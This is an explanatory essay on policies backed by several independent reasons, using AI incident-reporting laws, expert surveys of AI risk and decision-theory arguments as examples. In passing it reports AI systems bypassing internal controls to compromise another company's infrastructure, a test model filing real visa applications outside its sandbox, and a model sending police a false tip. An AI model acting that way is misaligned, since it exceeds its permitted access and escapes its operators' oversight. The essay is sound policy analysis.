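# Policies supported by several independent reasons, and how they hold up when people disagree about AI risk

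## What it means for a policy to have several independent reasons

People sometimes support the same artificial intelligence (AI) policy for different reasons, even when they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Philosophers call an event overdetermined when it has two or more causes, each enough to bring it about. The word also fits a policy with two or more reasons, each enough to justify it. Supporters tend to present such a policy as safer than one based on a single argument. It sometimes is, depending on how the reasons relate to one another and who holds them.

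Laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents to a public agency make a good test case, because several governments have them and their backers disagree about their purpose. California's took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a limit of 72 hours, or 24 in some cases, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. US federal law had no general duty of this kind as of September, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026).

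California's definition covers unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), a loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get round safety controls (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). It mostly excludes ordinary consumer harm. A better example is a broader law requiring developers to report, within days, any event in which their model seriously harmed someone, played a part in a cyberattack, or broke out of the limits its operator had set.

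### Four reasons and what they cost

Consumer protection is the most familiar reason for incident reporting. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, mention a $25.6 million fraud committed with AI's help and a system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* includes a less serious case, in which an AI agent bought eggs for a user who had only asked it to check prices. A regulator who sees the reports can spot a faulty product and pursue its maker. But consumer protection supports a new law only to the extent that the law addresses harms existing rules miss. The Federal Trade Commission can already act against companies that misrepresent the safety of their systems, and all 50 states require notice of certain data breaches, as Merken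 and Scarcella point out.

Security officials are concerned about cyberattacks. Early notice of an attack gives other possible victims time to defend themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. A month earlier, University of Toronto researchers had shown that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, find this result even more worrying. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues for a legal mandate on such national-security grounds and groups frontier AI development with civilian nuclear power and aviation.

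Another concern is loss of control, the fear that AI systems will act against their operators' wishes and that nobody will be able to stop them. Anyone who takes this seriously wants to hear about small escapes before large ones happen. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model under test had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them, so a consumer lawyer would have little to act on, but the episode was a valuable warning. Existing law is weakest in cases like this, because a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it if no breach,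 consumer harm or loss to investors follows.

Engineers want incident reports so that they can avoid repeating each other's mistakes. Aviation is the usual model. Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and counted at least eight voluntary programmes at the Federal Aviation Administration alone, for pilots, air traffic controllers, technicians and others. Near-misses are valuable for this purpose because they reveal weaknesses that have not yet hurt anyone.

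Reporting requirements also have drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists several. Broad definitions produce so many reports that the serious ones are hard to find, and tight deadlines lead companies to report before anyone understands what happened. Companies also share less information informally if sharing can trigger a legal duty. The Forum is an industry body with an interest in lighter obligations, but evidence from other industries supports one of these points. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a fine discourages the candour that learning depends on. Plaintiffs or prosecutors may also obtain a frank report.

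### Reasons that suffice and reasons that do not

A *reason* for a policy is an argument for it, including the argument's factual and moral premises. A *sufficient reason* would justify the policy despite its downsides, even if it were the only reason. An *overdetermined policy* has at least two sufficient reasons.

Sufficiency is a demanding standard. Shared learning probably isn't a sufficient reason for a mandatory law, since voluntary and confidential schemes often serve learning better. Consumer protection might be, depending on how much existing law leaves uncovered. Early warning and defence against cyberattack look stronger, because delay does harm in both cases and a company may prefer to stay silent. A person could therefore accept all four arguments and still think only two of them are sufficient.

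Two other kinds of policy look similar to one with several independent reasons. One is justified only by its reasons taken together, and the other is justified almost entirely by a single reason, with the rest as side benefits. Suppose the reporting law's drawbacks total 10 units, on any scale, and its benefits can simply be added together.

| Kind of policy | Worth of the four reasons | Total | Total without the largest |
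|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermined | 14, 12, 3, 2 | 31 | 17 (still worth the cost) |
| Reasons suffice only together | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 9 (no longer worth it) |
| One main reason with side benefits | 14, 1, 1, 1 | 17 | 3 (no longer worth it) |

An advocate can truthfully list four benefits for a policy in any row, so the number of benefits doesn't show which row a policy belongs in. A better guide is the *removal test*, which means taking away one reason at a time and checking whether the others still justify the policy. A policy can pass this test even if none of its reasons is sufficient alone. For example, four reasons worth 4 units each total 16, and the policy remains justified if any one is removed but not if two are. Real benefits also overlap, so adding them up this way overstates a policy's value.

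The reasons must also be independent, meaning they can fail separately. A *shared premise* is an assumption that several reasons depend on, so they fail together if it is false. All four reasons for incident reporting depend on developers noticing incidents. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company detected it only in late September. The four reasons also depend on someone competent reading the reports, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a duty to report does not by itself create the capacity to respond. If the agency files the reports unread, they provide no consumer protection, early warning or other benefit.

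### One person's reasons and a group's

A policy can be overdetermined for one person, meaning that the person has more than one sufficient reason to support it. An analyst might believe that AI-assisted attacks are growing and that models may escape human control, and would support the reporting law for either reason alone. If the worry about control turns out to be mistaken, the analyst still has good grounds for the law.

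A policy can also be overdetermined across a group. A consumer lawyer, a security official and a researcher who studies loss of control might all sign the same letter in support of the law. The letter contains three sufficient reasons, but each signatory may accept only one of them and think the other two weak. In that case, none of them has a second reason to fall back on. If the security official learns that attackers gain more from the reports than defenders do, the official has no reason left to support the law, whatever the other two believe. The group's different reasons broaden support, which helps to pass a law but is little evidence of how well any one supporter has guarded against error.

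Both forms matter, because people are uncertain about AI and also disagree with one another. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts of AI progress came from each expert's own uncertainty and the rest from disagreement among experts.

The group form can reach a long way. In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a tool that people can keep under control and expect its large effects to take decades. They reject drastic interventions premised on superintelligence. Yet they call for policies that reduce uncertainty about AI, and incident reports do exactly that. (The two have since written a joint essay on common ground with the authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress.)

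### What people disagree about

A *view of AI risk* is a set of beliefs about what harms AI might cause, how likely and severe they are, and how soon they might happen. People also differ in the moral weight they give to each harm, and a single percentage leaves out most of this information.

People disagree widely even about how likely an AI catastrophe is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a 2023 survey question about the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to a slightly altered question at a public event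 at Harvard fell in the 40–60% band, though the attendees were not a random sample. Language models are a poor guide to the range of opinion because their answers vary much less than the researchers' did. When Kauk put the same question to 241 models, the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%.

Surveys define "catastrophe" at very different levels of severity, which complicates the comparison. The two most useful recent sources are *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), based on a three-round poll of 272 experts in late 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a poll in May and June 2026. The Institute's panel includes superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests.

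| Outcome | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute | Median expert: 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm, by 2030 | Saeri and colleagues | Mean of 21.5% for one risk category, dangerous AI capabilities, without new safeguards |
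| One AI-driven event causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute | Median expert 62%, superforecaster 70%, member of the public 35% |

Two people who quote 2% and 62% may hold much the same beliefs about the world. This helps the case for reporting laws, because an event on the scale of the last row is enough to make reports useful, and most forecasters expect one. The middle row deserves more caution because Saeri and colleagues let experts rate only the risks they specialise in, and they concede that specialists may give their own subject high ratings.

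People also disagree about timing. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports spring 2026 forecasts of when AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster gave 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

People also disagree about how AI might cause harm, whether through deliberate misuse, loss of control, concentration of power, or the fraud and discrimination that already happen. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts to pick their top three concerns from 24 risks, only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5% chose concentration of power, the second most common. This disagreement bears more directly on policy than disagreement about how likely harm is, because policies that suit one mechanism can be useless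 against another.

Moral weight is the hardest to measure, and more data will not settle how to rank different kinds of harm. The same study rated authoritarian lock-in as equal to a million deaths, while acknowledging that the right figure might be closer to a hundred million. Its scale had no proper place for harm to animals or to AI systems.

The survey that looks most closely at the beliefs behind the risk estimates is older and smaller. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About 10% (111 people) replied. Two thirds of them were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety. Only 87 reached the final third of the questionnaire.

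Respondents to Field's survey were divided on several claims about AI risk. 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 35% that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI. The answers clustered into two outlooks, one of AI as a controllable tool and the other of AI as an uncontrollable agent. On the claim about turning AI off, safety researchers averaged 1.29 on a five-point scale of agreement and academics averaged 2.93. This contrast rests on few people, since every average for the safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that seven of them answered.

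Field suggests that scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research. The correlations supporting this are weak, and they would also appear if people who were already worried read more about the subject.

Respondents mostly agreed on other points. About 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Since 43% called the risks overstated, at least a fifth of respondents must have thought so while also saying that researchers should be concerned, assuming the same people answered both questions. Respondents could therefore agree that the risks deserve concern without agreeing on how large they are. Agreeing on this also did not commit them to supporting a particular law or accepting its costs.

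Having several reasons for a law, such as one requiring incident reporting, raises three questions. Does each reason add to the case, or do the reasons depend on the same premises and count the same benefit twice? Would the law still be worth having if one's view of AI risk were badly wrong? Will people who support it for different reasons keep supporting it when they have to settle the details, or if one of those reasons no longer applies?

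## How far several reasons add up

A policy with several sufficient reasons is worth adopting if even one of them is sound, meaning that all its premises are true. Write p₁ for the chance that the first reason is sound, p₂ for the second, and so on up to pₙ. If the reasons are independent, the chance that every one of them fails is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The chance that at least one is sound is therefore:

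1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose there are three independent arguments for a law, any one of which would be enough to justify it. If each has a 40% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.6³, or 78.4%. So someone who thinks each argument is probably wrong can still think the law is probably justified.

### Reasons that share a premise

The chance that at least one reason holds is much lower if the reasons share a premise. Suppose all three reasons depend on an assumption with a 50% chance of being true, and each also depends on its own premise, with an 80% chance. Each reason still has a 40% chance of being sound, because 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. But if the shared assumption is false, all three fail. If it is true, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The overall chance is therefore half of that, 49.6%.

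| Number of reasons, each 40% likely | Independent | All sharing a premise that is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 49.6% |
| 5 | 92.2% | 49.98% |

Adding more reasons that share the premise can't raise the total above 50%. Evidence about the premise itself can now help far more than another such reason. Raising the premise's probability from 50% to 60% lifts the three-reason total to 59.5%. A reason that doesn't need the premise helps even more. Two reasons that share it and one separate reason, still at 40% each, give a total of 68.8%.

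Two reasons can also give a policy more support than they would if they were independent. If one is sound only when AI progress is fast and the other only when it is slow, they are never both sound, so the chance that at least one is sound is the sum of their separate chances. If each has a 40% chance, that sum is 80%, compared with 64% for independent reasons.

We can find shared premises by listing everything that must be true for each reason to hold, including the assumptions nobody argues about. A shortened version for the incident-reporting law might look like this.

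| Reason | Capabilities will keep rising fast | The rule can be enforced | Developers notice incidents | A premise of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Existing law misses many harms |
| Defence against cyberattack | Not needed | Needed | Needed | Warnings help defenders more than attackers |
| Early warning of loss of control | Needed | Needed | Needed | Small escapes resemble large ones |
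| Shared learning | Not needed | Partly needed, since some firms would report anyway | Needed | Engineers can use other firms' reports |

Someone who expects AI progress to stall would reject the early-warning reason but could still accept the others. The cyberattack reason, for example, doesn't depend on further progress, because publicly available models can already power an adaptive worm. But all the reasons assume that developers will notice incidents. If there is only a 70% chance of that, the chance that the case for the law holds is at most 70%, however strong the other premises are.

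The case for a law requiring a licence to train very large models depends more on shared premises. The law's supporters might cite engineered pandemics, loss of control and the concentration of power in a few companies. These seemingly separate reasons probably all require capabilities to keep rising fast, and they all require the rule to be enforceable. If those two premises are independent and have chances of 60% and 70%, the chance that any of the three reasons holds is at most 42%. Export controls on AI chips have a similar weakness, since they serve none of their purposes if smugglers get round them.

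Listing the premises behind each reason won't reveal every dependence between them, because two reasons with no premise in common may still rely on the same forecast or on disclosures by the same company.

### Reasons against, and reasons too weak to suffice

Anyone who counts reasons for a law this way should count the reasons against it the same way. The definition of a sufficient reason already includes the known costs, but some objections are uncertain and would be decisive if true. Suppose there are two such objections to incident reporting: attackers will learn more from leaked reports than defenders will, and fear of leaks will make companies stop looking for incidents. If each has a 30% chance of being sound and everything is independent, the chance that neither holds is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Three reasons for the law at 40% each gave a 78.4% chance that at least one holds, so the chance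 that at least one reason holds and neither objection does is 78.4% × 49%, or 38.4%.

The two objections also share a premise, that the agency can't keep reports confidential. If they either both hold or both fail, the chance that neither holds is 70%, and the law has a 54.9% chance of being justified. An opponent who treats them as separate objections is double-counting, as is an advocate who lists one reason three times.

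Insufficient reasons need a different calculation, because one sound reason is not enough to justify the law. The usual method is to multiply each benefit by its probability, add the results and subtract the cost. Suppose again that the law costs 10 units, and that each of three reasons has a 50% chance of delivering a benefit of 8. None of them would justify the law alone, even if it were certain. Together they have an expected benefit of 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, so the law's expected net benefit is 2 units.

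A shared premise raises the risk that the law provides no benefit, without changing this average. That risk is 12.5% if the three reasons are independent and 50% if they are all right or all wrong together.

Counting the same benefit twice overstates the average total. For example, a consumer advocate and a security official may both cite lower losses from AI-assisted fraud. The second argument makes that benefit more likely, but not twice as large. If two of the three reasons refer to the same 8 units, those units have a 75% chance of arriving and are worth 6 on average instead of 8. The total falls from 12 to 10, and the law only breaks even.

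### Many weak arguments

Most real arguments about AI policy are weaker still and make a conclusion only somewhat more likely. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, Holden Karnofsky credits Jonah Sinick, a former colleague at the charity evaluator, with the contrast between relying on many weak arguments and relying on one relatively strong one.

Sinick trained as a mathematician and used to look for a single strong argument on every important question. Sinick's answer to one of these questions, whether reducing AI risk was a good use of charitable money, kept swinging as new evidence came in. New evidence tended to support the views of other people whose arguments seemed worse. Sinick concluded that they were combining many weak, mostly independent arguments.

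Sinick's main example is the claim that a degree in a quantitative subject raises earnings. Six weak arguments support it, including that graduates in these subjects earn more, that many well-paid jobs need quantitative skills, and that the claim is conventional wisdom. Each argument has a decent reply. One reply is that able people choose these subjects and would have earned more anyway. If each reply has a 50% chance of succeeding and the replies are independent, the chance that all six succeed is about 1.5%. Sinick allowed for some overlap between the replies and settled on roughly 90% confidence in the claim.

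That calculation uses the formula for sufficient reasons, which doesn't quite fit because a weak argument is still weak even if its rebuttal fails. A better way to combine weak arguments is to estimate how much more likely each would be to turn up if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose each of the six is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the claim is true. Starting from even odds, six independent arguments give odds of about 11 to 1, or a probability of 92%, which is close to Sinick's figure. If all six come from a single source, they count as one argument and give only 60%.

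Sinick gave an example of this danger. An investor likes a start-up because its sector is growing, colleagues favour the sector, talented people are joining it and the project looks good on its merits. If the sector is in a bubble, the bubble may explain all four observations.

Readers also objected that people can easily invent weak arguments for a conclusion they already favour and ignore weak arguments against it. People surrounded by one political camp hear dozens of its weak arguments and few of its opponents'. Another objection was that a plain list of points hides how an argument fits together. Doubt about one premise is fatal if the conclusion needs every premise, but minor if any one premise would be enough.

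In reply, Sinick recommended listing the weak arguments on both sides before judging and, when the stakes are high, asking opponents to supply theirs. Sinick also argued that a true claim should attract more and better arguments than a false one, so a lopsided list is some evidence. This second argument is the least convincing of the replies, because the length of a list may depend more on what its author already believed than on what is true. A reader pointed this out, and Sinick had started out thinking that the claim about degrees was probably true.

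Sinick also suggested deriving four to eight separate predictions from a claim before looking at the evidence, then checking them. This method is easier to defend because it leaves less room to pick favourable arguments afterwards. Sinick accepted that selection and hidden dependence were serious weaknesses, and in the end recommended using both methods together.

### One chain of reasoning or several perspectives

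Karnofsky's contrast between "sequence thinking" and "cluster thinking" is more about decisions than beliefs. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model of the problem, makes a best guess at each step and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, the person looks at the decision from several perspectives, notes which choice each one supports and gives more weight to those that seem more certain.

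Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that funds research towards colonising space. A sequence thinker works out the value of each by multiplying estimates together. The figure for space is a guess, so the thinker cuts it by 95%, then by a further 75%, 80% and 95% for other doubts. These cuts leave 1/8,000 of the original figure, which was so large that the space charity may still win. A cluster thinker counts the space calculation as one uncertain point in that charity's favour. This thinker prefers the vaccine charity because it has a more reliable estimate, a better organisation and expert support, and because charities of its type have a better record.

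The two methods differ because cluster thinking limits how much any one uncertain view can count, which Karnofsky calls "sandboxing". If a shaky argument implies that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty, it gets no more weight than if it had implied 10 times. An argument gets more weight if it is more robust, which roughly means its conclusion would be more likely to stay the same if the person learned and thought more.

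Karnofsky gives several reasons to prefer cluster thinking when making a decision. One missing or misjudged step can make a long chain of reasoning go badly wrong. Successful forecasting systems tend to combine several models and don't let an extreme one dominate. A person whose judgement is impaired, for example by drink, does better to distrust an elaborate argument for doing something strange. But GiveWell uses sequence thinking heavily when investigating a topic, because it makes assumptions visible and can produce unconventional ideas. Karnofsky thinks sequence thinking is in shorter supply in the world than cluster thinking.

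In comments on the essay, Helen Toner observed that weighing many perspectives looks a lot like rationalising, where a person who loses one argument produces another. Karnofsky agreed that the two are hard to tell apart. Nick Beckstead worried about rationalising in this way himself, and proposed that anyone who loses one argument badly should re-examine the rest.

Beckstead's other objection matters more for AI. The case against an action might include "it would be rude", "it would be weird" and "it might cause a nuclear meltdown". The last point may be very uncertain, but it should outweigh any number of points about manners. Robert Wiblin similarly argued that if astronomers found that the universe was vastly larger than anyone had thought, a cluster thinker who had already given space colonisation the highest score for importance would not change their decision at all. He suspected that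 cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that it fails when the most is at stake. Karnofsky disagreed, replying that an ideal reasoner might sometimes also leave the decision unchanged after such a discovery.

A sequence thinker may let a small chance of human extinction from AI decide almost every question of AI policy. A cluster thinker treats the argument from extinction as one perspective among several and so leans towards measures that many perspectives support, such as incident reporting. Because cluster thinking caps the weight of each perspective, it may give too little weight to the one argument that turns out to matter. It also does not remove the problem of shared premises, since a person who splits one view into four "perspectives" counts it four times.

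### Robustness in science

Scientists have long valued results they can reach in more than one way. In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins wrote of simplified models that truth is "the intersection of independent lies". All models contain false assumptions, but if models with different false assumptions produce the same result, those assumptions are less likely to be responsible for it. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) traces the practice of using several methods to "triangulate" on one result back to Aristotle. Corfield (2008) explains in *Mathematical Robustness* that Wimsatt considers things robust if people can detect, measure or derive them in several independent ways. Corfield's example is the moons of Jupiter, whose reality was still in question when Galileo invited astronomers to look at the planet through his telescope.

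Shared premises also limit how far reasons add up. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* discusses an argument by Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni about families of models that share core assumptions but differ in their simplifications. If all the models yield the same result, modellers can be more confident that the core assumptions lead to it, but the agreement is no evidence that those assumptions are true. Similarly, three arguments for a law that all assume fast AI progress may strengthen the claim that the law is justified if progress is fast, but they give no reason to think fast progress is more likely.

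Even real independence doesn't always help. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, modelled a scientist who doesn't know whether an instrument works. A working instrument always reports the truth, and a broken one gives positive readings at random. Suppose the hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, an instrument has a 50% chance of working, and a broken one gives a positive reading half the time. If the instruments test the hypothesis directly, independence helps, as expected. Two positive readings from the same instrument raise the hypothesis's probability to 83%, while one from each of two independent instruments raises it to 90%.

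Now suppose the instrument has only a 20% chance of working, and a broken one gives a positive reading only 20% of the time. Two positive readings from the same instrument make the hypothesis 88% likely, compared with 84% for one positive reading from each of two different instruments. A broken instrument would rarely produce two positives in a row, so the second reading is good evidence that the instrument works. In general, if r is the chance that an instrument works and a is the chance that a broken one reads positive, repeating the test on one instrument is better than using two whenever (1 − r)(1 − a) is more than one half.

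The scope of this result depends on what "unreliable" means. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, object that an unreliable source is more likely to lean consistently one way than to answer at random. When they modelled unreliable sources this way, two fully independent sources always confirmed a hypothesis more strongly than the same source used twice, but partly independent sources still produced exceptions.

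Claveau and Grenier also found that testing a different consequence of a hypothesis can be worse than retesting the same one. In one of their examples, a first positive report raises the probability of a hypothesis from 50% to 79%. A second positive report from the same source leaves it at 79% if it concerns the same consequence, but lowers it to 67% if it concerns a different one. This is because each consequence is unlikely even if the hypothesis is true, so two positive reports start to suggest that the source is biased. They conclude that the value of variety is an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

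Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, modeled a biased source that still responds partly to the truth, such as a medical study with a commercial sponsor. As in Bovens and Hartmann's model, more varied evidence does not always give stronger confirmation, but the reason is different. They conclude that nobody can say how much a set of reports confirms without first making assumptions about where the reports came from.

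These results apply more to single premises than to whole policies. Laboratory tests, incident records and expert surveys may all provide evidence on whether current models help attackers, much as several instruments may test one hypothesis. The reasons for a policy usually don't support a single claim in this way. Consumer protection and defence against cyberattack, for example, are separate benefits, and the soundness of one is no evidence for the other. Having both is useful because the policy can still be justified if either one fails.

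### The removal test in court

US courts often have to decide whether a policy can stand without one of its reasons, because federal agencies tend to give several and judges sometimes find one faulty. Roberts (2003) stated the rule for the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, in *BDPCS, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*. The court will uphold the agency's decision "so long as any one of the grounds is valid", unless someone shows that the agency would not have acted on that ground if the others had been unavailable.

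BDPCS bid nearly $874 million for 17 radio-spectrum licences but failed to make the down payment, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charged it a default penalty of about $67.7 million. More than two years after the auction, BDPCS made new legal arguments against the penalty. The FCC rejected them on the merits, and also because they were late and BDPCS had not first raised them with the relevant bureau. Roberts found both procedural grounds valid and upheld the FCC's decision without considering the merits.

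The rule combines two separate questions: whether the remaining ground is good enough, and whether the agency would have acted on it. The D.C. Circuit's *Syracuse Peace Council v. Federal Communications Commission* (1989) sets a stricter test for the second, under which the court may uphold the decision if the agency "would clearly have acted" on the valid ground alone. Judges must then be persuaded that the agency would have gone ahead, whereas under the 2003 wording they assume so until someone shows otherwise.

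The 1989 case also offers a way to answer the second question. The FCC had stopped enforcing its "fairness doctrine", which required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and air contrasting views. It gave constitutional and policy grounds and called them "inextricably intertwined", but the D.C. Circuit separated them. In a 1985 report, the FCC had firmly concluded that the doctrine was bad policy while declining to rule on whether it was constitutional. The policy ground alone had therefore already been enough to convince the FCC. Supporters of an AI law can similarly check their own reasons by asking whether they backed such a law before they came across the newer argument for it.

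When a decision needs all its grounds, a problem with one can put the whole decision in doubt, as a recent case shows. The Defense Department had listed the drone maker DJI as a Chinese military company based on two findings, that DJI received state assistance and that it contributed to China's defence industry. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) assumed that the law required both, because both sides agreed it did. The D.C. Circuit upheld the first finding. But the department had blacked out its whole explanation of the second in the public record, and the lower court had filled the gap with its own reasoning. Courts may not do that, so the D.C. Circuit sent the case back for reconsideration. The opinion doesn't cite the BDPCS rule, but the same distinction appears where Garcia noted that it was unclear whether new reasons the department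 had since published for listing DJI were "independently sufficient".

Removing reasons one at a time can miss the policy's dependence on a shared premise, though. For the three reasons that share a premise with a 50% chance of being true, dropping any one reason lowers the chance that the policy is justified only from 49.6% to 48%, so each reason seems to matter little. Dropping the shared premise lowers that chance to zero. A full removal test therefore has to remove premises as well as reasons.

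## When many reasons for one policy are a warning sign

The formulas for adding up reasons assume that nobody picked the reasons to suit the conclusion. Sinick's readers pointed out how easily people pick them that way. Some claims to have several reasons are themselves suspicious.

In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Gregory Lewis describes a donor, Oliver, who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor answers that she mainly cares about human welfare, Oliver replies that the opera is best for that too. He could be right, but it would be a remarkable coincidence, and Eleanor may suspect that he simply loves opera. *Suspicious convergence* refers to claims like Oliver's that one option is best by several unrelated standards. Such claims are unlikely enough to be true that they suggest bias.

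### Good by several standards, or best by all of them

Lewis's argument has three premises:

1. Two standards for judging options usually agree only loosely.
2. If there are many options and the standards agree only loosely, the best option by one standard is rarely the best by the other.
3. People who are committed to an option often find new reasons for it when they accept a new standard, instead of changing their minds.

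It follows that when a committed person calls their option best by both standards, bias is a likelier explanation than coincidence.

Lewis explains the first premise by imagining every option plotted on a chart, with one standard on each axis. If the standards are unrelated, the points form a shapeless cloud, and an option's score on one standard doesn't predict its score on the other. If they are perfectly correlated, the points form a straight line, and the same option must be best on both. Most real pairs of standards fall in between. For example, people who run fast also tend to throw far.

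Even then, the best runner is seldom the best thrower, partly because elite athletes train for one event at the expense of the other. The second cause is chance. The fastest servers in tennis aren't the best players, because many people serve almost as fast and one of them is likely to be better at everything else.

Suppose someone ranks 100 policies by two unrelated standards. The policy at the top of the first list is equally likely to hold any place on the second, so the chance that it tops both is 1%. But about 25 policies will be above the median on both standards, and about 12 will be above the median on three unrelated standards (100 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5). The right-hand column below gives the figures for standards with a correlation of 0.5, assuming that scores follow bell curves.

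| Outcome among 100 policies | Unrelated standards | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The same policy tops two lists | 1% chance | About 11% chance |
| Above the median on two standards | 25 policies | 33 policies |
| Above the median on three standards | 12 or 13 policies | 25 policies |

One policy often serves several goals well, but it would be surprising if it were the best policy for all of them. Incident reporting could easily be useful to consumers, network defenders and people worried about loss of control. It would be odd if it were the best available policy for all three, since consumers might gain more from stronger rules on refunds or liability. Lewis makes the same distinction about vegan diets. It is plausible that they are best for animals and generally better for health and the environment, but not that they are best for all three and for taste as well.

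An overdetermined policy doesn't have to be the best by any standard, since a sufficient reason only has to outweigh the policy's drawbacks. That may still be much harder than beating the median. If only one policy in ten is worth adopting by each of three unrelated standards, only one in a thousand is worth adopting by all three. An advocate who claims three sufficient reasons is therefore claiming something rarer than one who claims three benefits. Standards are also more likely to agree by chance when there are few options. If a legislature has only four draft bills, two unrelated standards have a 25% chance of ranking the same one first.

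### How much to discount a committed advocate

Lewis finds examples of the third premise among effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good. Some join the movement and then conclude that their existing career is the best one for them. Others come to believe that the far future matters overwhelmingly, and then decide that the poverty or animal charities they already supported are the best way to improve it. They object that working directly on the far future is speculative, but so is the effect of poverty relief on it, and they seldom check whether some other indirect route would do more. Lewis admits to having argued this way about global poverty.

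Oliver's bias should lower Eleanor's confidence in what he tells her, although he may still be right. Suppose the opera is best for the arts, and there is an 11% chance that it is also best for welfare. Nine in ten analysts judge such questions correctly, and the tenth is an enthusiast who always says "best for both". If a randomly chosen analyst says the opera is best for both, the chance that this is true is 55%. If half the analysts are enthusiasts, the chance is only 20%.

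Nobody knows these proportions in real disputes, so Lewis suggests indirect checks. One is whether people who came to the opera first endorse it more often than people who first thought about welfare. People can also check themselves, and should be suspicious if they have changed their mind on a major question but kept every practical conclusion. Lewis still advises Eleanor to keep talking to Oliver, because she may be mistaken about his bias, a biased person can know useful things, and he can easily accuse her of bias in return.

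Convergence can also have an innocent explanation, since the standards may share a common cause. Lewis suggests that rival moral theories agree about lying and theft partly because philosophers discard theories that clash too badly with common sense. In AI policy, a well-staffed agency would serve both consumers and network defenders, so it is no surprise if both groups want one. A common cause makes agreement less suspicious, but it is often also a shared premise, which makes the reasons more likely to fail together.

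Coalition-builders can also reply that they look for convergence on purpose. A legislative aide who screens 100 proposals for one that three groups can accept should expect to find about a dozen that all three rate above average. Choosing one of them involves no coincidence, because the aide had the three standards before finding the policy. Oliver started with the opera and found the standards afterward. Lewis also sees such common ground as an opportunity for cooperation, because what is best for one cause will often be fairly good for another.

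### Belief overkill

In 1976 the political scientist Robert Jervis described a similar habit, which he called "belief overkill". People who lean towards one side of a decision tend to adjust their other beliefs until they all support it. Baron's *Belief-Overkill in Political Judgments* (2009) quotes Jervis's example of the debate over banning nuclear weapons tests. Supporters of a ban believed that testing was a serious medical danger, would not lead to much better weapons and raised international tension. Opponents usually took the opposite view on all three points. But the health effects of fallout have nothing to do with the military value of a test, so we would expect many people to have thought testing was both dangerous and useful.

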